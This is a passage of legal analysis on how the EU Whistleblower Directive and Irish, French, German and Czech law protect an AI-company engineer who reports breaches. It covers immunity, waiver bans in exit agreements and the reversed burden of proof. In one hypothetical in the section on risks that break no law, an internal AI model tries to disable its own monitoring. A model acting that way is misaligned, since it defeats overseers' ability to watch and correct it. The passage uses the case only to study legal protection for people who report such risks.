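An engineer who took model weights to prove that a risk assessment is missing would fail the necessity test, because the weights would not help prove it. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Training code could be relevant if the breach lay in the code itself, but a few lines or a screenshot would normally be enough to reveal it.

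The two official explanations differ on which crimes count as self-standing, which matters for the restricted folder. Recital 92 leaves hacking and physical trespass to national criminal law, with no exception for someone looking for evidence. The European Commission describes self-standing offences as those that are unrelated to the report or not necessary for revealing a breach. On that reading, an engineer who broke into a system to save the only proof of a breach might escape punishment. The recital is the safer guide for her because it is part of the adopted law and specifically mentions hacking. Even under the recital, Article 21(7) protects the report itself, so a prosecution for hacking would not allow the company to sue her for telling the authority what she found.

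According to the Commission, about half of the member states transposed Article 21(3) incorrectly, mostly by leaving out the condition that an offence must be "self-standing" to cancel the immunity. The omission matters because some countries criminalise taking trade secrets. If any offence cancels the immunity, an employee could lose it by collecting her evidence.

Article 21(3) covers information "which is reported or publicly disclosed". If the engineer copies 500 files and reports three, this wording does not protect her for the other 497. She also has no immunity yet if the company catches her copying before she has reported anything. The Government Accountability Project counts 5.5 member states whose laws protect people only from the moment they report, with Belgium as the half because only its public-sector law has this limit. It warns that this limit leaves whistleblowers defenceless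 while they gather evidence.

### Irish, French and German law

The Irish rules are in the Law Reform Commission's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (2014), a consolidated text that includes later amendments. The main German provision is section 35 of the Whistleblower Protection Act (Hinweisgeberschutzgesetz), which follows the Directive closely. The three laws differ more on defamation, evidence gathering and risks that involve no breach of law than on the engineer's basic defence.

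| Question | Ireland | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company sue for breach of secrecy? | No, if the report is a "protected disclosure" | No, if she reasonably believed that all the information was necessary | No, if she reasonably believed that passing on the information was necessary |
| Can it sue for defamation? | Yes, but she has a special defence | The immunity in criminal law does not apply, but she can rely on freedom of expression | The general immunity has no exception for defamation |
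| Is she immune for obtaining the evidence? | The immunity provisions do not mention it | From criminal liability for taking documents, if she learned their contents lawfully | Yes, unless obtaining it was a separate crime |
| Does the law cover a danger that breaks no rule? | Yes, if it threatens anyone's health or safety | Yes, if it threatens the public interest | Not on that ground alone |

In Dublin, the claim over the release record would fail because section 14 of the Irish Act bars civil claims over a protected disclosure, except for defamation. The Act presumes that a disclosure is protected until someone proves otherwise, so the company would bear the burden of proof that recital 97 describes. The Act has no separate necessity test, but it protects only information that the worker reasonably believes tends to show wrongdoing. This requirement should exclude the product plan, as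 the Directive does.

The Irish immunity excludes defamation, where a protected disclosure has only qualified privilege, a defence that fails if the claimant proves malice. Article 21(7) of the Directive expressly includes defamation and has no test of motive, so the Irish exception seems to fall short of it. In criminal cases, the Law Reform Commission's text gives whistleblowers a defence to offences of disclosing information if they can show that they reasonably believed the disclosure was protected. The defence does not cover offences of obtaining information, such as unauthorised access to a computer.

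The engineer in Paris has civil immunity only if she reasonably believed that reporting the information in its entirety ("l'intégralité") was necessary. Read literally, this means she might lose immunity for everything she reported because of one unnecessary attachment. Under Recital 91, she would lose protection only for the unnecessary information, and a French judge should follow that reading as far as the statute allows.

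In a case that reached the Cour de cassation (2018), France's highest court for civil and criminal matters, a man had given documents to a woman, and prosecutors charged her with receiving them. The appeal court held that protection under employment law could not excuse a crime. Both defendants relied on Article 122-9 of the Penal Code, a new defence for whistleblowers who reveal legally protected secrets, and the Cour de cassation annulled the judgment so that another court could apply the defence.

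At that time, Article 122-9 did not mention the taking of documents. *Amendement n° CL149* (Waserman, 2021) proposed to extend it to anyone who takes, reveals or receives the secret or confidential data. The final 2022 act covers whistleblowers who take, divert or receive documents, and their accomplices, but only if the whistleblower learned of the information lawfully. It therefore protects an engineer who copies a report she is allowed to read, but probably not one who learned what a restricted folder contained by breaking into it.

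The Cour de cassation limited Article 122-9 again on 13 January 2026, holding that it does not apply to defamation. The defendant had reported a former business partner's cosmetics business to the authorities and then attacked him in a LinkedIn article. The court let the defendant rely on freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, according to a student's note on the judgment, *L'auteur d'une diffamation peut-il bénéficier du statut protecteur de lanceur d'alerte ?* (Marivaux, 2026). He still lost, because he had not checked his facts and wanted to harm his former partner.

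The engineer would be in a stronger position than the defendant, who had obtained his information outside an employment relationship. The court reserved a more protective test for people who disclose confidential information from their work. But courts applying that test still consider good faith, which Article 6 of the Directive does not require. Marivaux points out that the judges read Article 122-9 literally, although they could have interpreted it in the defendant's favour because it is a criminal defence.

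The more protective test comes from *Halet v. Luxembourg*, a 2023 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights arising from the LuxLeaks disclosures. Raphaël Halet, an employee of the accounting firm PwC, copied 16 documents about clients' taxes and gave them to a journalist. Luxembourg's courts fined him €1,000, and the European Court held that this violated his freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court weighed the public interest in the documents against the harm to PwC, among other factors. Employees cannot easily predict how a court will weigh such factors, so Article 10 is a useful fallback but protects them less reliably than the Directive's immunity.

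### Serious risks that break no law

The largest gap in the immunity is that Article 21 protects only reports of breaches, and a danger is not a breach unless a rule within the Directive's scope forbids it. Suppose the engineer learns that a model the company uses only internally has tried to disable its own monitoring, and that managers have decided to carry on. If no rule in scope applies to internal use, the Directive gives her neither immunity nor its other remedies, however serious the danger. The company could enforce the nondisclosure agreement and dismiss her for breaking it. The employees who called for a right to warn in 2024 were worried about this kind of risk.

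An employee can often present a safety concern as a breach of Article 55 of the AI Act, which covers the assessment and reduction of systemic risks. This works best when the model is already on the market and the company has not assessed its risks or has done nothing to reduce them. If the company has assessed a risk properly and the employee disagrees with its judgment, she has much less to report.

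A worker can also report a breach before it happens, if it is very likely to occur. For example, if the company plans to release a model on Friday and nobody has begun the required risk assessment by Wednesday, she can report this before the release. A fear that models will become uncontrollable in five years does not qualify, because no particular breach is yet very likely.

Finally, Article 5(1) covers acts that defeat the object or purpose of a rule without openly breaking it. For example, the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. A developer might divide one training run between two companies on paper to keep each below the threshold. An employee could report this as defeating the rule's purpose, even if it were formally legal.

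The AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, but that is weak support for arguing that every dangerous model defeats the Act's purpose. Recital 42 of the Directive ties the provision to abusive practices as the Court of Justice defines them, which normally means artificial arrangements that satisfy the letter of a rule to gain an advantage, so a company that does something lawmakers never regulated is not abusing a rule.

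Some national laws also lack these provisions. The European Commission found that several states had left out acts that defeat a rule's purpose, and that several had omitted key parts of the definition of reportable information, such as breaches that are very likely to occur.

If all these arguments fail, the engineer may still be protected if she reasonably but wrongly believed that her report fell within the Directive's scope. Her own messages could defeat this argument, though. If she told a colleague that the plan was "legal but reckless", the company's lawyers would quote that to argue that she never believed she was reporting a breach.

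Irish and French law largely close the gap. In Ireland, a worker can report that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, even if no rule forbids it. In France, a worker can report a threat or harm to the public interest. Ucanss, the employers' body for the French social security system, notes that the 2022 act dropped an earlier requirement that the threat be serious. The AI Act does not have to be listed for either law to cover breaches of it, because the Irish Act includes any failure to comply with a legal obligation and the French act includes any violation of EU law.

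Under the Irish law, a matter does not count as wrongdoing if detecting it is the job of the worker or her employer, unless the employer was involved in it. This exclusion does not affect the engineer, because she reported her own employer. But it might apply to an employee of an outside testing firm who finds a danger in a developer's model.

The German law protects reports of crimes, of certain offences punishable by fines, and of breaches of listed laws. An engineer in Munich has to fit her concern into one of these categories, and a danger to the public is not enough by itself. If it fits none of them, she could rely on *Halet*, in which the court accepted that the public interest can extend to lawful but reprehensible conduct. The court gives such information less weight than evidence of illegality.

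Pressure to widen the Directive itself comes from bodies that deal with whistleblowing in general. NEIWA (2026), a network of European whistleblowing authorities, lists the limited scope among the problems that amendments should fix. The European Economic and Social Committee reports that many stakeholders find the scope too narrow, though mainly because it leaves out social and workplace issues.

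### The employers' case for secrecy

AI developers have good reasons to resist a wider immunity. They cannot recall model weights once someone has copied them, and a thief could run the model without the company's safeguards. An employee who took the weights to expose security that breaches Article 55 of the AI Act could cause the harm that article is meant to prevent. The company's security staff would see only a large file leaving the network and could not tell whether she was a whistleblower or a spy.

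Employers can also object that the necessity test relies on the employee's judgment. If she reasonably but wrongly believes that her report must include a secret, the company has no claim against her for any resulting harm. If the law covered any concern about risk, an employee who merely disagreed with a decision to release a model could disclose confidential test results based on her own forecast.

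These arguments are strongest against publication and against taking weights, which the Directive protects only in limited circumstances. They are much weaker against a report to an authority, which must keep trade secrets confidential. The AI Act also lets the Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models. An employee can therefore tell the Commission which file to request instead of copying it, unless she has reason to think the company will delete it.

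From June 2018, Ireland gave trade secrets extra protection. A worker accused of unlawfully disclosing one had a defence only if she had acted to protect the general public interest, although motive did not matter for other disclosures. Parliament repealed that rule from 1 January 2023, when it brought the Act into line with the Directive. An AI developer in Dublin that sues over a trade secret in a protected disclosure can no longer defeat the worker's defence by challenging her motives.

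## The ban on signing rights away

Article 24 of the Directive, the waiver ban, applies to the exit agreement that the company has offered the engineer. Immunity gives her a defence if the company sues her over the release record, but it does not affect the agreement or help a colleague who signs the same agreement and never dares to report.

### What Article 24 covers

Article 24 of the EU Whistleblower Directive requires member states to ensure that nobody can waive or limit the Directive's rights and remedies through "any agreement, policy, form or condition of employment". Its one example is a "pre-dispute" agreement to use arbitration, meaning one that the parties sign before they have anything to argue about.

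The rights include reporting straight to an authority, going public under the conditions of Article 15, keeping one's identity confidential and getting free, independent advice. The remedies include the reversed burden of proof and compensation. A contract term that caps the engineer's damages at three months' salary, or gives her only two weeks to sue, limits a remedy even though it has nothing to do with secrecy. Immunity would not help her against such a term, because nobody is suing her.

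Waiving a right means giving it up entirely, while limiting it means adding a condition, such as having to get the legal department's approval before contacting a regulator.

"Agreement" covers the employment contract, a separate nondisclosure agreement, an exit agreement and the rules of an equity plan that an employee accepts. It also covers collective agreements between employers and unions. Article 3(4) protects the freedom to conclude collective agreements, but they may not reduce the Directive's protection. "Policy" extends the ban to rules that nobody signs, such as a line in the staff handbook. "Condition of employment" extends it to anything a person must accept to get or keep a job.

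"Form" is the least clear word. It could mean a document, such as a checklist that leavers fill in, or, if read with "of employment", a type of work such as freelancing. The choice between these readings makes little difference, because a signed checklist is usually also an agreement and Article 4 already protects freelancers.

The arbitration example in Article 24 matters more, because clauses like the one in Sarah Wynn-Williams's severance agreement with Meta keep disputes out of court. In the explanatory notes to its whistleblower bill, the German government says the ban covers any arbitration agreement that restricts or rules out going to court. A company could argue instead that an arbitration clause should stand if the arbitrator applies every rule in Article 21, since no right would then be limited. But that reading would make the example redundant, because Article 24 already bans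 any clause that takes away a right.

According to Recital 91 of the Directive (European Union, 2019), an employer should not be able to use loyalty clauses, confidentiality agreements or nondisclosure agreements to stop a report, deny protection or punish the person who reported, if the information was necessary for revealing the breach. The recital therefore leaves nondisclosure agreements in force for other information.

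Immunity protects one disclosure after it has happened, and a court will look at what the person handed over and why. The waiver ban in Article 24 applies from the day a worker signs an agreement, and it prevents the agreement from restricting any protected disclosure, including future ones. The ban also applies without any link to a report. Retaliation has to be "prompted" by a report, so a company that gives every departing employee the same exit agreement can argue that no report prompted it. Under Article 24, that argument is no defence.

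Article 24 requires member states to ban such waivers but leaves the consequences to them. It does not specify whether an offending clause is wholly or partly void, and it sets no penalty for using one.

### What survives of four common clauses

A general nondisclosure agreement still covers product plans, customer data, model weights and anything else the engineer does not need to disclose in order to reveal a breach, but it cannot stop her from reporting the missing risk assessment. Some agreements, like OpenAI's until 2024, also forbid people to admit that the agreement exists. In the EU, that term could not stop her from showing the agreement to an independent adviser, because Article 20 gives her access to advice on her rights.

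The waiver ban in Article 24 also leaves most of a non-disparagement clause in force, because it protects only reports and public disclosures that meet the Directive's conditions. The engineer can criticise the company to an authority as far as is necessary to reveal the breach. She can tell the public that the company released a model without the required assessment if Article 15 allows it. But if she calls the managers reckless on a podcast without revealing any breach, the Directive does not protect her.

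Article 24 is particularly weak where the facts are already public. The German government's notes, citing recital 43, exclude from protection people who report information already fully available to the public. A clause that forbids criticism based on public facts may therefore bind a worker, unless ordinary contract law or freedom of expression defeats it. Most of OpenAI's lifelong ban on criticism might have survived Article 24.

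A contractual duty to tell the company before contacting an authority cannot be enforced against a worker who makes a protected report. Article 10 lets a worker go to an authority directly. Member states may only encourage internal reporting, and only where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the worker sees no risk of retaliation. The European Commission has criticised several states whose laws require people to report internally first. Since states may not require this, a company can hardly require it by contract. The duty would also reveal who is reporting, which Article 16 is meant to prevent.

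The company can still invite staff to raise concerns internally. It can also require notice before disclosures that the Directive does not protect, such as a conference talk about an unreleased model.

A departing employee's declaration that she knows of no breach is the hardest of these clauses to assess. On its face it is a statement of fact, so it waives no rights. But an engineer who has reported confidentially must lie, refuse to sign or reveal that she made the report. If she signs, the company may later argue that she never believed in the breach, or claim damages for a false statement.

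The argument about belief is fairly weak. Protection under Article 6 depends on what she reasonably believed when she reported, so a declaration she signed months later, with money at stake, proves little. The declaration would count for more if she had signed it first and then reported facts she already knew when she signed.

The claim for damages is more dangerous for her. Article 21(4) leaves acts unrelated to the report to national law, and the company would argue that signing a false declaration is such an act. She would reply that the company made a payment to her conditional on giving up her confidentiality, which limits a right under the Directive. Her argument seems stronger if the company attached money to the signature, but the text does not settle the point. A court could probably still weigh the declaration as evidence. A company that only wants to learn about problems can ask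 departing employees an optional question instead.

### How national laws put the ban into effect

Almost every member state has a waiver ban. The Government Accountability Project's study gives 22 states full marks on this standard, including Ireland, France, Germany and Italy. The Czech Republic, Greece, Lithuania and the Netherlands get half marks, and Luxembourg gets none. Only two of the study's 20 standards have higher average scores. A worker in Luxembourg would have to ask a judge to interpret ordinary contract law in line with Article 24.

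The laws with full marks all contain the provisions but word them differently. Ireland's rule, section 23 of the Protected Disclosures Act, dates from 2014, and the Law Reform Commission's text shows that it remained in the Act after the changes made to comply with the Directive. Germany's rule is section 39 of the Whistleblower Protection Act, published in the official gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt (2023). France added Article 12-1 to its 2016 anti-corruption law, known as Sapin II, through *LOI no 2022-401 du 21 mars 2022* (2022). Italy's rule is Article 22 of Decree 24/2023.

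| Provision | What it catches | Effect | Exception for settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, section 23 | Terms that restrict protected disclosures, exclude any part of the Act, or bar certain lawsuits | Void to that extent | None |
| France, Article 12-1 | Any waiver or limit, in law or in fact, in any form | Void automatically | None |
| Germany, section 39 | Agreements that limit rights under the Act | Ineffective | None |
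| Italy, Article 22 | Waivers and settlements of rights under the decree | Invalid | Yes, in protected settings |

The French rule is the widest because it covers limits "de fait", meaning in practice, which can include pressure that leaves the right formally intact. For example, OpenAI threatened to bar people from share sales if they did not sign. This did not forbid anyone to report, so an employer could argue that such a threat is not a waiver. Under the French wording, an employee could answer that it limits her rights in practice.

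The German rule has the narrowest wording because it mentions only agreements. An AI developer might argue that its publication policy is not an agreement because it issued the policy unilaterally. The government's notes make that defence harder, since they describe the Act's protections as mandatory and apply section 39 to collective agreements and company-level rules as well as individual contracts. They also cite access to the authorities as a leading example of a right that nobody can sign away.

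Irish law is the most specific about lawsuits. Section 23 voids any term that would stop a worker from bringing a claim under the Act or from suing for breach of contract over anything done because of her disclosure. If the company withheld a promised bonus because she had reported, her general promise not to sue would not protect the company.

### Settling a dispute that has already begun

Suppose the engineer sues over her dismissal and the company offers her €200,000 to drop the case. A settlement for less than full compensation is an agreement that limits a remedy, so Article 24, read literally, would let her take the money and still pursue the claim. No sensible company would pay on those terms, so she would have to litigate to judgment even if she would rather have the money now.

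The best textual argument for allowing settlements is the word "pre-dispute", which suggests that lawmakers were worried about people who sign before they know what they are giving up. An employee who already has a claim and a lawyer can judge what the claim is worth. Whistleblower campaigners also seem to regard settlement as a normal way to end a case. The Government Accountability Project, for example, complains that laws without interim relief let employers drag out proceedings rather than negotiate a settlement.

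On the other side, Article 24 covers "any" agreement, and the word "including" introduces an example without narrowing the rule. An employee who agrees to arbitration after a dispute has begun can still be awarded everything she is owed, whereas a settlement ends her claim.

A whistleblower may not be negotiating freely when she signs away her rights. Recital 99 recognises that she may be unable to pay legal fees at the start of a case, especially if she is unemployed and blacklisted. A large company could also treat payments to whistleblowers as a running cost. Recital 95 similarly warns that where the law lets employers pay compensation instead of reinstating people, this could become a "systematic practice", particularly in larger organisations, and discourage others from reporting.

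These objections are much stronger against some promises than others. A claim for lost salary belongs to the engineer, and the public loses little if she settles it for €200,000. The right to report exists to help enforce EU law, which is the Directive's purpose under Article 1. If she also promised to withdraw her report, to ignore the authority's questions or never to report again, she would be giving up something that protects other people. Recital 91 rules out using contracts to prevent reports, and it doesn't distinguish between contracts made before and after a dispute begins.

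Under the most defensible reading of Article 24, a whistleblower can settle a claim for past harm but cannot sell her right to report. A release of claims for future retaliation, such as a bad reference next year, should also be invalid, because she would be giving up a claim before any dispute over it exists. The Court of Justice has not yet confirmed this reading, and a national court could take a stricter view.

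Italy has a workable compromise. Its law recognises a settlement of whistleblower rights only if the parties conclude it in one of the protected settings under Italian labour law. This addresses the worry about pressure on workers better than a ban would, since the worker can still take the money. It does less to stop companies from paying for silence, because a worker can freely agree to a settlement that is bad for the public.

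Ireland is the riskiest of the four countries for a company that wants to settle. Section 23 voids a term to the extent that it would stop a person from bringing proceedings under the Act, as the €200,000 settlement would. It contains no exception, unlike section 14B of Irish employment equality law, which Better Regulation's *Non-disclosure agreements* (2024) reproduces. Section 14B, in force since 20 November 2024, bans nondisclosure agreements between employers and staff about matters such as harassment, except for agreements under certain statutory settlement procedures and agreements that meet set conditions.

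A judge could conclude from the contrast that section 23 allows no settlements. The company would answer that section 23 is ten years older and deals with a different problem, so its failure to mention settlements proves little. It could add that the strict reading would hurt the workers the Act protects. The company has a good argument about the purpose of the Act, but the wording favours the strict reading.

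### Void clauses that people still obey

An invalid clause can still keep somebody quiet. The engineer has vested units worth €320,000. Suppose a lawyer tells her that a clause threatening them is 90 per cent likely to be void if she makes a protected disclosure. The remaining 10 per cent is still an expected loss of €32,000, more than two and a half months of her salary, and she gains nothing financially by speaking. Without a lawyer, she would probably put the risk much higher. According to Recital 89, people who are unsure whether the law will protect them may decide not to report.

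If a court strikes out only the unlawful part of a clause, as under Irish law, a company has an incentive to write the broadest clause it can. It ends up no worse off in court than a company that drafted carefully, and until then it benefits from everyone who believes the clause and never challenges it. Those people, like most of the departing employees who signed OpenAI's exit agreement, do not appear in any judgment, so case law will understate the problem.

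The Directive already requires some notices. Under Article 9, a company's internal reporting procedure must include clear information on how to report to the authorities. Article 13 requires authorities to explain on their websites when a person who reports to them is safe from liability for breaking confidentiality. French companies' internal rules must also mention the legal protection of whistleblowers. These notices help an employee who looks for them, but the engineer reads the threat in her exit agreement, and none of these rules requires the agreement to include a correction.

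Carve-out wording would do that. A carve-out is a sentence that excludes protected disclosures from a duty of secrecy or silence, and its phrasing matters a good deal. An exception for disclosures "required by law" does not cover the engineer, because the Directive allows her to report but doesn't oblige her to. An exception for disclosures "permitted by applicable law" is accurate, but she would need a lawyer to tell her what it permits. A useful version might read:

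> You may report a suspected breach of the law to any competent authority without telling us, and give it the documents needed to show the breach. In some cases the law also protects you if you go public. Using these rights will not affect your pay or your shares.

With this wording, the company gives up nothing that the law lets it keep. The limit on documents preserves the necessity test, and "in some cases" reflects the conditions of Article 15. The same sentences should appear in the employment contract, the exit agreement and the equity plan. At OpenAI, some of the terms that threatened vested units were in the documents of a separate holding company, so a carve-out in the exit agreement alone might not have reassured a careful reader.

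The Directive does not require a carve-out for whistleblowing reports, so a company that leaves one out breaks no rule by that alone. The risk of a penalty could still give it a reason to include one. Article 23 requires member states to punish anyone who hinders a report or attempts to, and a void clause can be such an attempt even if it fails to stop a report. Punishing attempts makes sense because, as the German government's notes point out, successful obstruction normally stays hidden. The notes define hindering as preventing or restricting a report, mainly by intimidating the person, and they require intent.

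Intent would be easy to prove if the company's lawyers quoted a void clause in a letter to a known whistleblower, but much harder if the company had simply copied a standard contract from its American parent.

The maximum German fine for hindering is €50,000, or €500,000 for companies under the Act. The government said the higher limit was needed to stop companies from accepting a fine as a price worth paying. But two departing employees with the engineer's holdings would together have €640,000 in vested units, so a large AI developer could threaten its staff with far greater losses than the fine it risks.

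Other states may be even weaker. The European Commission found that a few had not correctly introduced penalties for attempts to hinder reporting, or had defined hindering by a closed list that might not cover the use of a void clause. In the Government Accountability Project's study, 22 states get full marks for the waiver ban but only 8 for effective and dissuasive sanctions. Most states therefore void these clauses but give companies little reason to stop writing them.

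In France, a court that convicts someone of obstructing a report can also order its decision to be posted or published. Former colleagues who signed the same clause might then learn that it cannot stop them from reporting. But someone has to bring a case first, so a compulsory carve-out would probably do more than a higher fine.

### The engineer's exit agreement

If Irish, French or German law governs the exit agreement, the waiver ban's effect on the engineer's non-disparagement clause depends on whether she signs the agreement.

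If she signs, she keeps every right the Directive gives her. She can still answer the authority's questions, send it further documents it needs, and sue over her dismissal. She reported in month 21, and the authority normally has three months to respond, so around the time she leaves she may be able to publish what she knows about the missing assessment if no appropriate action has followed. The clause could not prevent that, and the company could not take her units for it. But she would lose the freedom to criticise the company on other subjects or to repeat what newspapers had already reported.

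The company might argue that the agreement settles a dispute, because it came after her report and dismissal. That argument is weak, since the company is offering her only units she had already earned. The argument would be stronger if the company paid her a further sum to drop her dismissal claim, but even then the agreement could not bar her from speaking to the authority.

Refusing to sign is riskier because a court would have no signed promise to strike out, and the company would rely on a rule in its equity plan that takes units from leavers who do not sign. She could argue that this rule limits her rights, because it makes her units depend on a promise that partly covers protected disclosures. The company would reply that the promise also covers ordinary criticism, which it may lawfully restrict.

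In Paris, the words "de fait" should help her, because the threat to €320,000 is a practical limit on her freedom to report. In Dublin, she would have to show that the plan's rule restricts protected disclosures, and the rule would be void only to that extent. In Munich, section 39 applies to the plan as an agreement. She could also rely there on the government's notes, which treat any legal transaction that breaks the ban on retaliation as void under the Civil Code. But she would need to show that her report prompted the threat, and the company could answer that it makes the same threat to everyone who leaves.

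## The reversed burden of proof

If the engineer sues over her dismissal, the company will probably say it dismissed her for poor performance. She probably lost access to her work email when she left, so she has little evidence to dispute this. Article 21(5) of the Directive makes the company prove its reasons.

The burden of proof determines who loses when evidence is missing or evenly balanced. In civil cases, whoever makes a claim ordinarily has to prove every part of it, so the engineer would have to prove that she reported, that the company harmed her, and that it did so because of the report. If the judge found her account and the company's equally likely, she would lose.

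EU discrimination law eases this rule. A woman who claims that her employer passed her over because of her sex must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, such as a remark by her manager or a pattern in who gets promoted. The employer must then prove that it did not discriminate.

The European Union went further in Article 21(5). Once the engineer proves that she made a report and suffered a detriment, the court presumes retaliation, even without facts suggesting a link between the two. The company must then prove its grounds, so she wins if neither side has evidence of motive.

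The rule applies in proceedings before a court or "other authority", which can include a labour inspectorate. It is of little use in a criminal trial, where the court must presume the accused innocent. NEIWA reports that indirect retaliation is particularly hard to prove in states that treat retaliation as a crime.

### Proving the report

A company that cannot justify a dismissal has a strong incentive to argue that there was no report. The engineer's best evidence against this is a dated acknowledgement. Article 11 requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days, and Article 9 sets the same deadline for a company's internal channel. An acknowledgement from month 21 proves both that she reported and that she did so before the poor rating.

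A whistleblower may not have an acknowledgement of her report, because an authority can skip it at her request or if it reasonably believes that sending one would put her confidentiality at risk. She can then rely on Article 18, which requires companies and authorities to keep a record of every report. Someone who reports by phone or in a meeting must get the chance to check, correct and sign any transcript or minutes. But the recipient may keep these records only as long as necessary, so the whistleblower should also keep her own copy.

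A report must also communicate information on a breach. "We released the model without the risk assessment" does this, but "I'm uneasy about this release" probably does not.

Anonymity makes authorship harder to prove. Article 6(3) protects people who report anonymously if they are later identified and suffer retaliation, but they still have to show that the report was theirs. If the engineer uses a web form that gives her a case number and a password, she could later open the file with the password to support her claim that she wrote the report. She could also leave a dated copy with a lawyer. Without evidence like this, she would have to rely on the report's content, which would not single her out if a dozen colleagues knew the same facts.

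The company may also dismiss a colleague of the reporting person because it wrongly thinks he sent the anonymous report. Article 4(4) extends the protective measures to colleagues and helpers "where relevant", but Article 21(5) mentions only a detriment suffered by "the reporting person". Under a literal reading, the colleague would have to prove retaliation under the ordinary rule. He could argue that Article 4(4) gives him the presumption as well, but he cannot establish that he made a report, which is the first thing the presumption requires, so he would need to establish something else in its place.

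### Problems raised as part of the job

AI developers pay evaluation engineers and red-teamers, who attack models to expose weaknesses, to find problems, and these employees routinely write to managers about what they find. If such a message does not count as a report, a red-teamer who loses her job over it does not get the presumption of retaliation.

In most member states, a disclosure made in the course of someone's job probably isn't protected. This was the weakest point in the Government Accountability Project's comparison, which gave 21 of the 27 member states no marks, four half marks and two full marks. Ireland, France and Germany are on its list of states that exclude these disclosures or protect them too little, usually because the law covers only reports made through formal channels.

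In March 2026 the Czech Supreme Administrative Court rejected the claim of an internal auditor whom the foreign ministry had dismissed during his probation (Nejvyšší správní soud, *6 Ads 191/2025*). He believed he was dismissed because of a critical audit report. The Czech whistleblower law was not yet in force when he lost his job, so the court applied the Directive directly, which it could do because his employer was the state. It held that the audit report was part of his basic job and not a whistleblower's report. The judges reasoned that auditors work openly and the people they audit expect them to find faults, whereas a whistleblower's report is exceptional and often secret. If audit reports counted, they added, everyone who does inspection or audit work would automatically be a whistleblower.

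The ministry did not have to give a reason for dismissing the auditor during probation, and the dismissal stood even though the court found that no clear reason had emerged from the evidence. If the presumption of retaliation had applied, he would have had a much better chance of overturning it.

The campaigners read the Directive more generously. The Government Accountability Project points out that Article 5(4) defines internal reporting as any oral or written communication of information on breaches within an organisation, with no exception for reports made as part of someone's job. It also relies on recital 62, which covers people who report because their duties require it.

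For ordinary memos, the court's reading of the text is more convincing. Recital 62 concerns duties to report to the authorities, and Article 6 protects people who reported internally "in accordance with Article 7", which covers reporting channels. The court's point about secrecy is weaker, since the Directive does not require anyone to report in secret. Its worry about auditors is reasonable, because under the generous reading a ministry or company would have to justify in court almost any criticism of an auditor's work.

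Auditors and safety staff can still become whistleblowers. The court stressed that the auditor had never tried to report his findings internally, externally or publicly. A red-teamer who has told her manager about a missing safeguard could therefore also report it through the company's reporting channel and get an acknowledgement within seven days. That is awkward if she must keep working with the team she reported, and companies with fewer than 50 workers are usually not required to have a channel. She can also report directly to an authority, as the engineer did.

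### When the employer acts first

A second Czech judgment, the Nejvyšší správní soud's *8 Ads 100/2025-81* of 22 October 2025, held that the whistleblower rules do not protect someone against dismissal when the company learns she is about to report and dismisses her before she does.

Kateřina Podrazilová became head of the Czech drug regulator in September 2023, on six months' probation, and commissioned an audit of the agency. On 18 December she presented the findings to its management. The health ministry's dismissal notice bore the same date, and she received it on 20 December. On 21 December she reported to the justice ministry, which receives whistleblowers' reports. By her account, she had to hand over her work within about an hour and immediately lost her laptop and all access.

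The Prague court that first heard the case thought the law also protected people preparing a report, and that the dismissal could have been retaliation. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned its judgment, holding that protection starts when a person reports. It compared the protection to a bulletproof vest, which doesn't help someone who puts it on after the shot. It also held that presenting an audit at a management meeting was not a protected public disclosure. The court accepted that she could still claim protection against anything that happened after 21 December, such as a bad reference.

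The judges relied on the word "prompted" in the Directive's definition of retaliation and on Article 6, which protects people who "reported". They also thought that protecting people who were only considering a report would remove their incentive to report quickly. But this reading also gives employers an incentive to dismiss people before they report. A manager who sees an engineer copying a release record on Friday could dismiss her that afternoon, and her report on Monday would come too late to protect her.

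The Government Accountability Project argues that the Directive's structure supports the opposite reading, because its protection should extend to conduct connected with a disclosure. It concedes that the text does not specify when protection begins. Courts in other states need not follow the Czech ruling, but an employee considering a report would be wise to make it before she tells a meeting what she has found. The ruling does not affect the engineer, who reported in month 21 and suffered her first detriment in month 22.

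### What the company has to prove

Once the presumption applies, Article 21(5) requires the company to prove "duly justified grounds" for what it did. Recital 93 instead describes the burden as proving that the action was "not linked in any way" to the report. The difference often doesn't matter. For example, if the company closed the engineer's whole team on a date it had fixed before she reported, it would pass both tests.

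The difference matters when a company had a good reason to dismiss someone and also resented her report. Suppose the engineer missed three project deadlines, two of them before her report, and company policy allows dismissal after the third. In month 24 her manager writes to HR that after her letter to the regulator she gets no more chances. The outcome depends on which test the judge applies and on how the company has treated other engineers who missed three deadlines.

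| What the company must prove | It dismissed the others too | It only warned the others |
|---|---|---|
| It had a good enough reason | Company wins | Company probably wins |
| It would have dismissed her even without the report | Company wins | Engineer wins |
| The report played no part at all | Engineer wins | Engineer wins |

Article 21(5) can support the lenient test in the top row, but the measure must have been "based on" the justified grounds, so a company cannot justify a dismissal by a fault it discovered a month later.

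The middle test fits the definition of retaliation best, because a report that made no difference to the outcome can hardly have "prompted" it. The strictest test depends on the recital alone, but "duly justified" is vague enough for a judge to hold that a reason mixed with revenge does not qualify. The Court of Justice has not ruled on the point.

Campaigners want a strict reversal of the burden of proof. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Burden of proof for whistleblower claims must be fully reversed* argues that if employers only have to show a justification, they will look for sham reasons. The network wants national laws to make employers prove both that their reasons were independent of the report and that the report did not affect the decision in any way. A 2014 Council of Europe recommendation would similarly require the employer to prove that its action was fair and not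 linked to the report.

The network also asks for "clear and convincing evidence" that the employer would have made the same decision without the report. This is the middle test in the table, with a higher standard of proof than Article 21(5) sets. It would let a company win despite some resentment, which the network's demand that the report must not have affected the decision at all would not allow.

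The Government Accountability Project makes a related complaint about investigations that a company opens because of a report. After the engineer reports, for example, the company might search two years of her expense claims until it finds a taxi ride she should have paid for herself. The improper claim is real, and the company might call it a justified reason for acting against her.

But employers can fairly object that the strict test would let people protect themselves from the consequences of their own misconduct by reporting someone else's. Suppose the authority looks into the missing risk assessment and discovers that the engineer had falsified test results for the same model. Nobody would have found out without her report, so a dismissal for the falsification is linked to it, and under the strict test any link defeats the employer's case. It is more sensible to ask whether the company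 would have looked into the matter if someone else had made the report. It would have had to examine the model's test results, but not her taxi rides.

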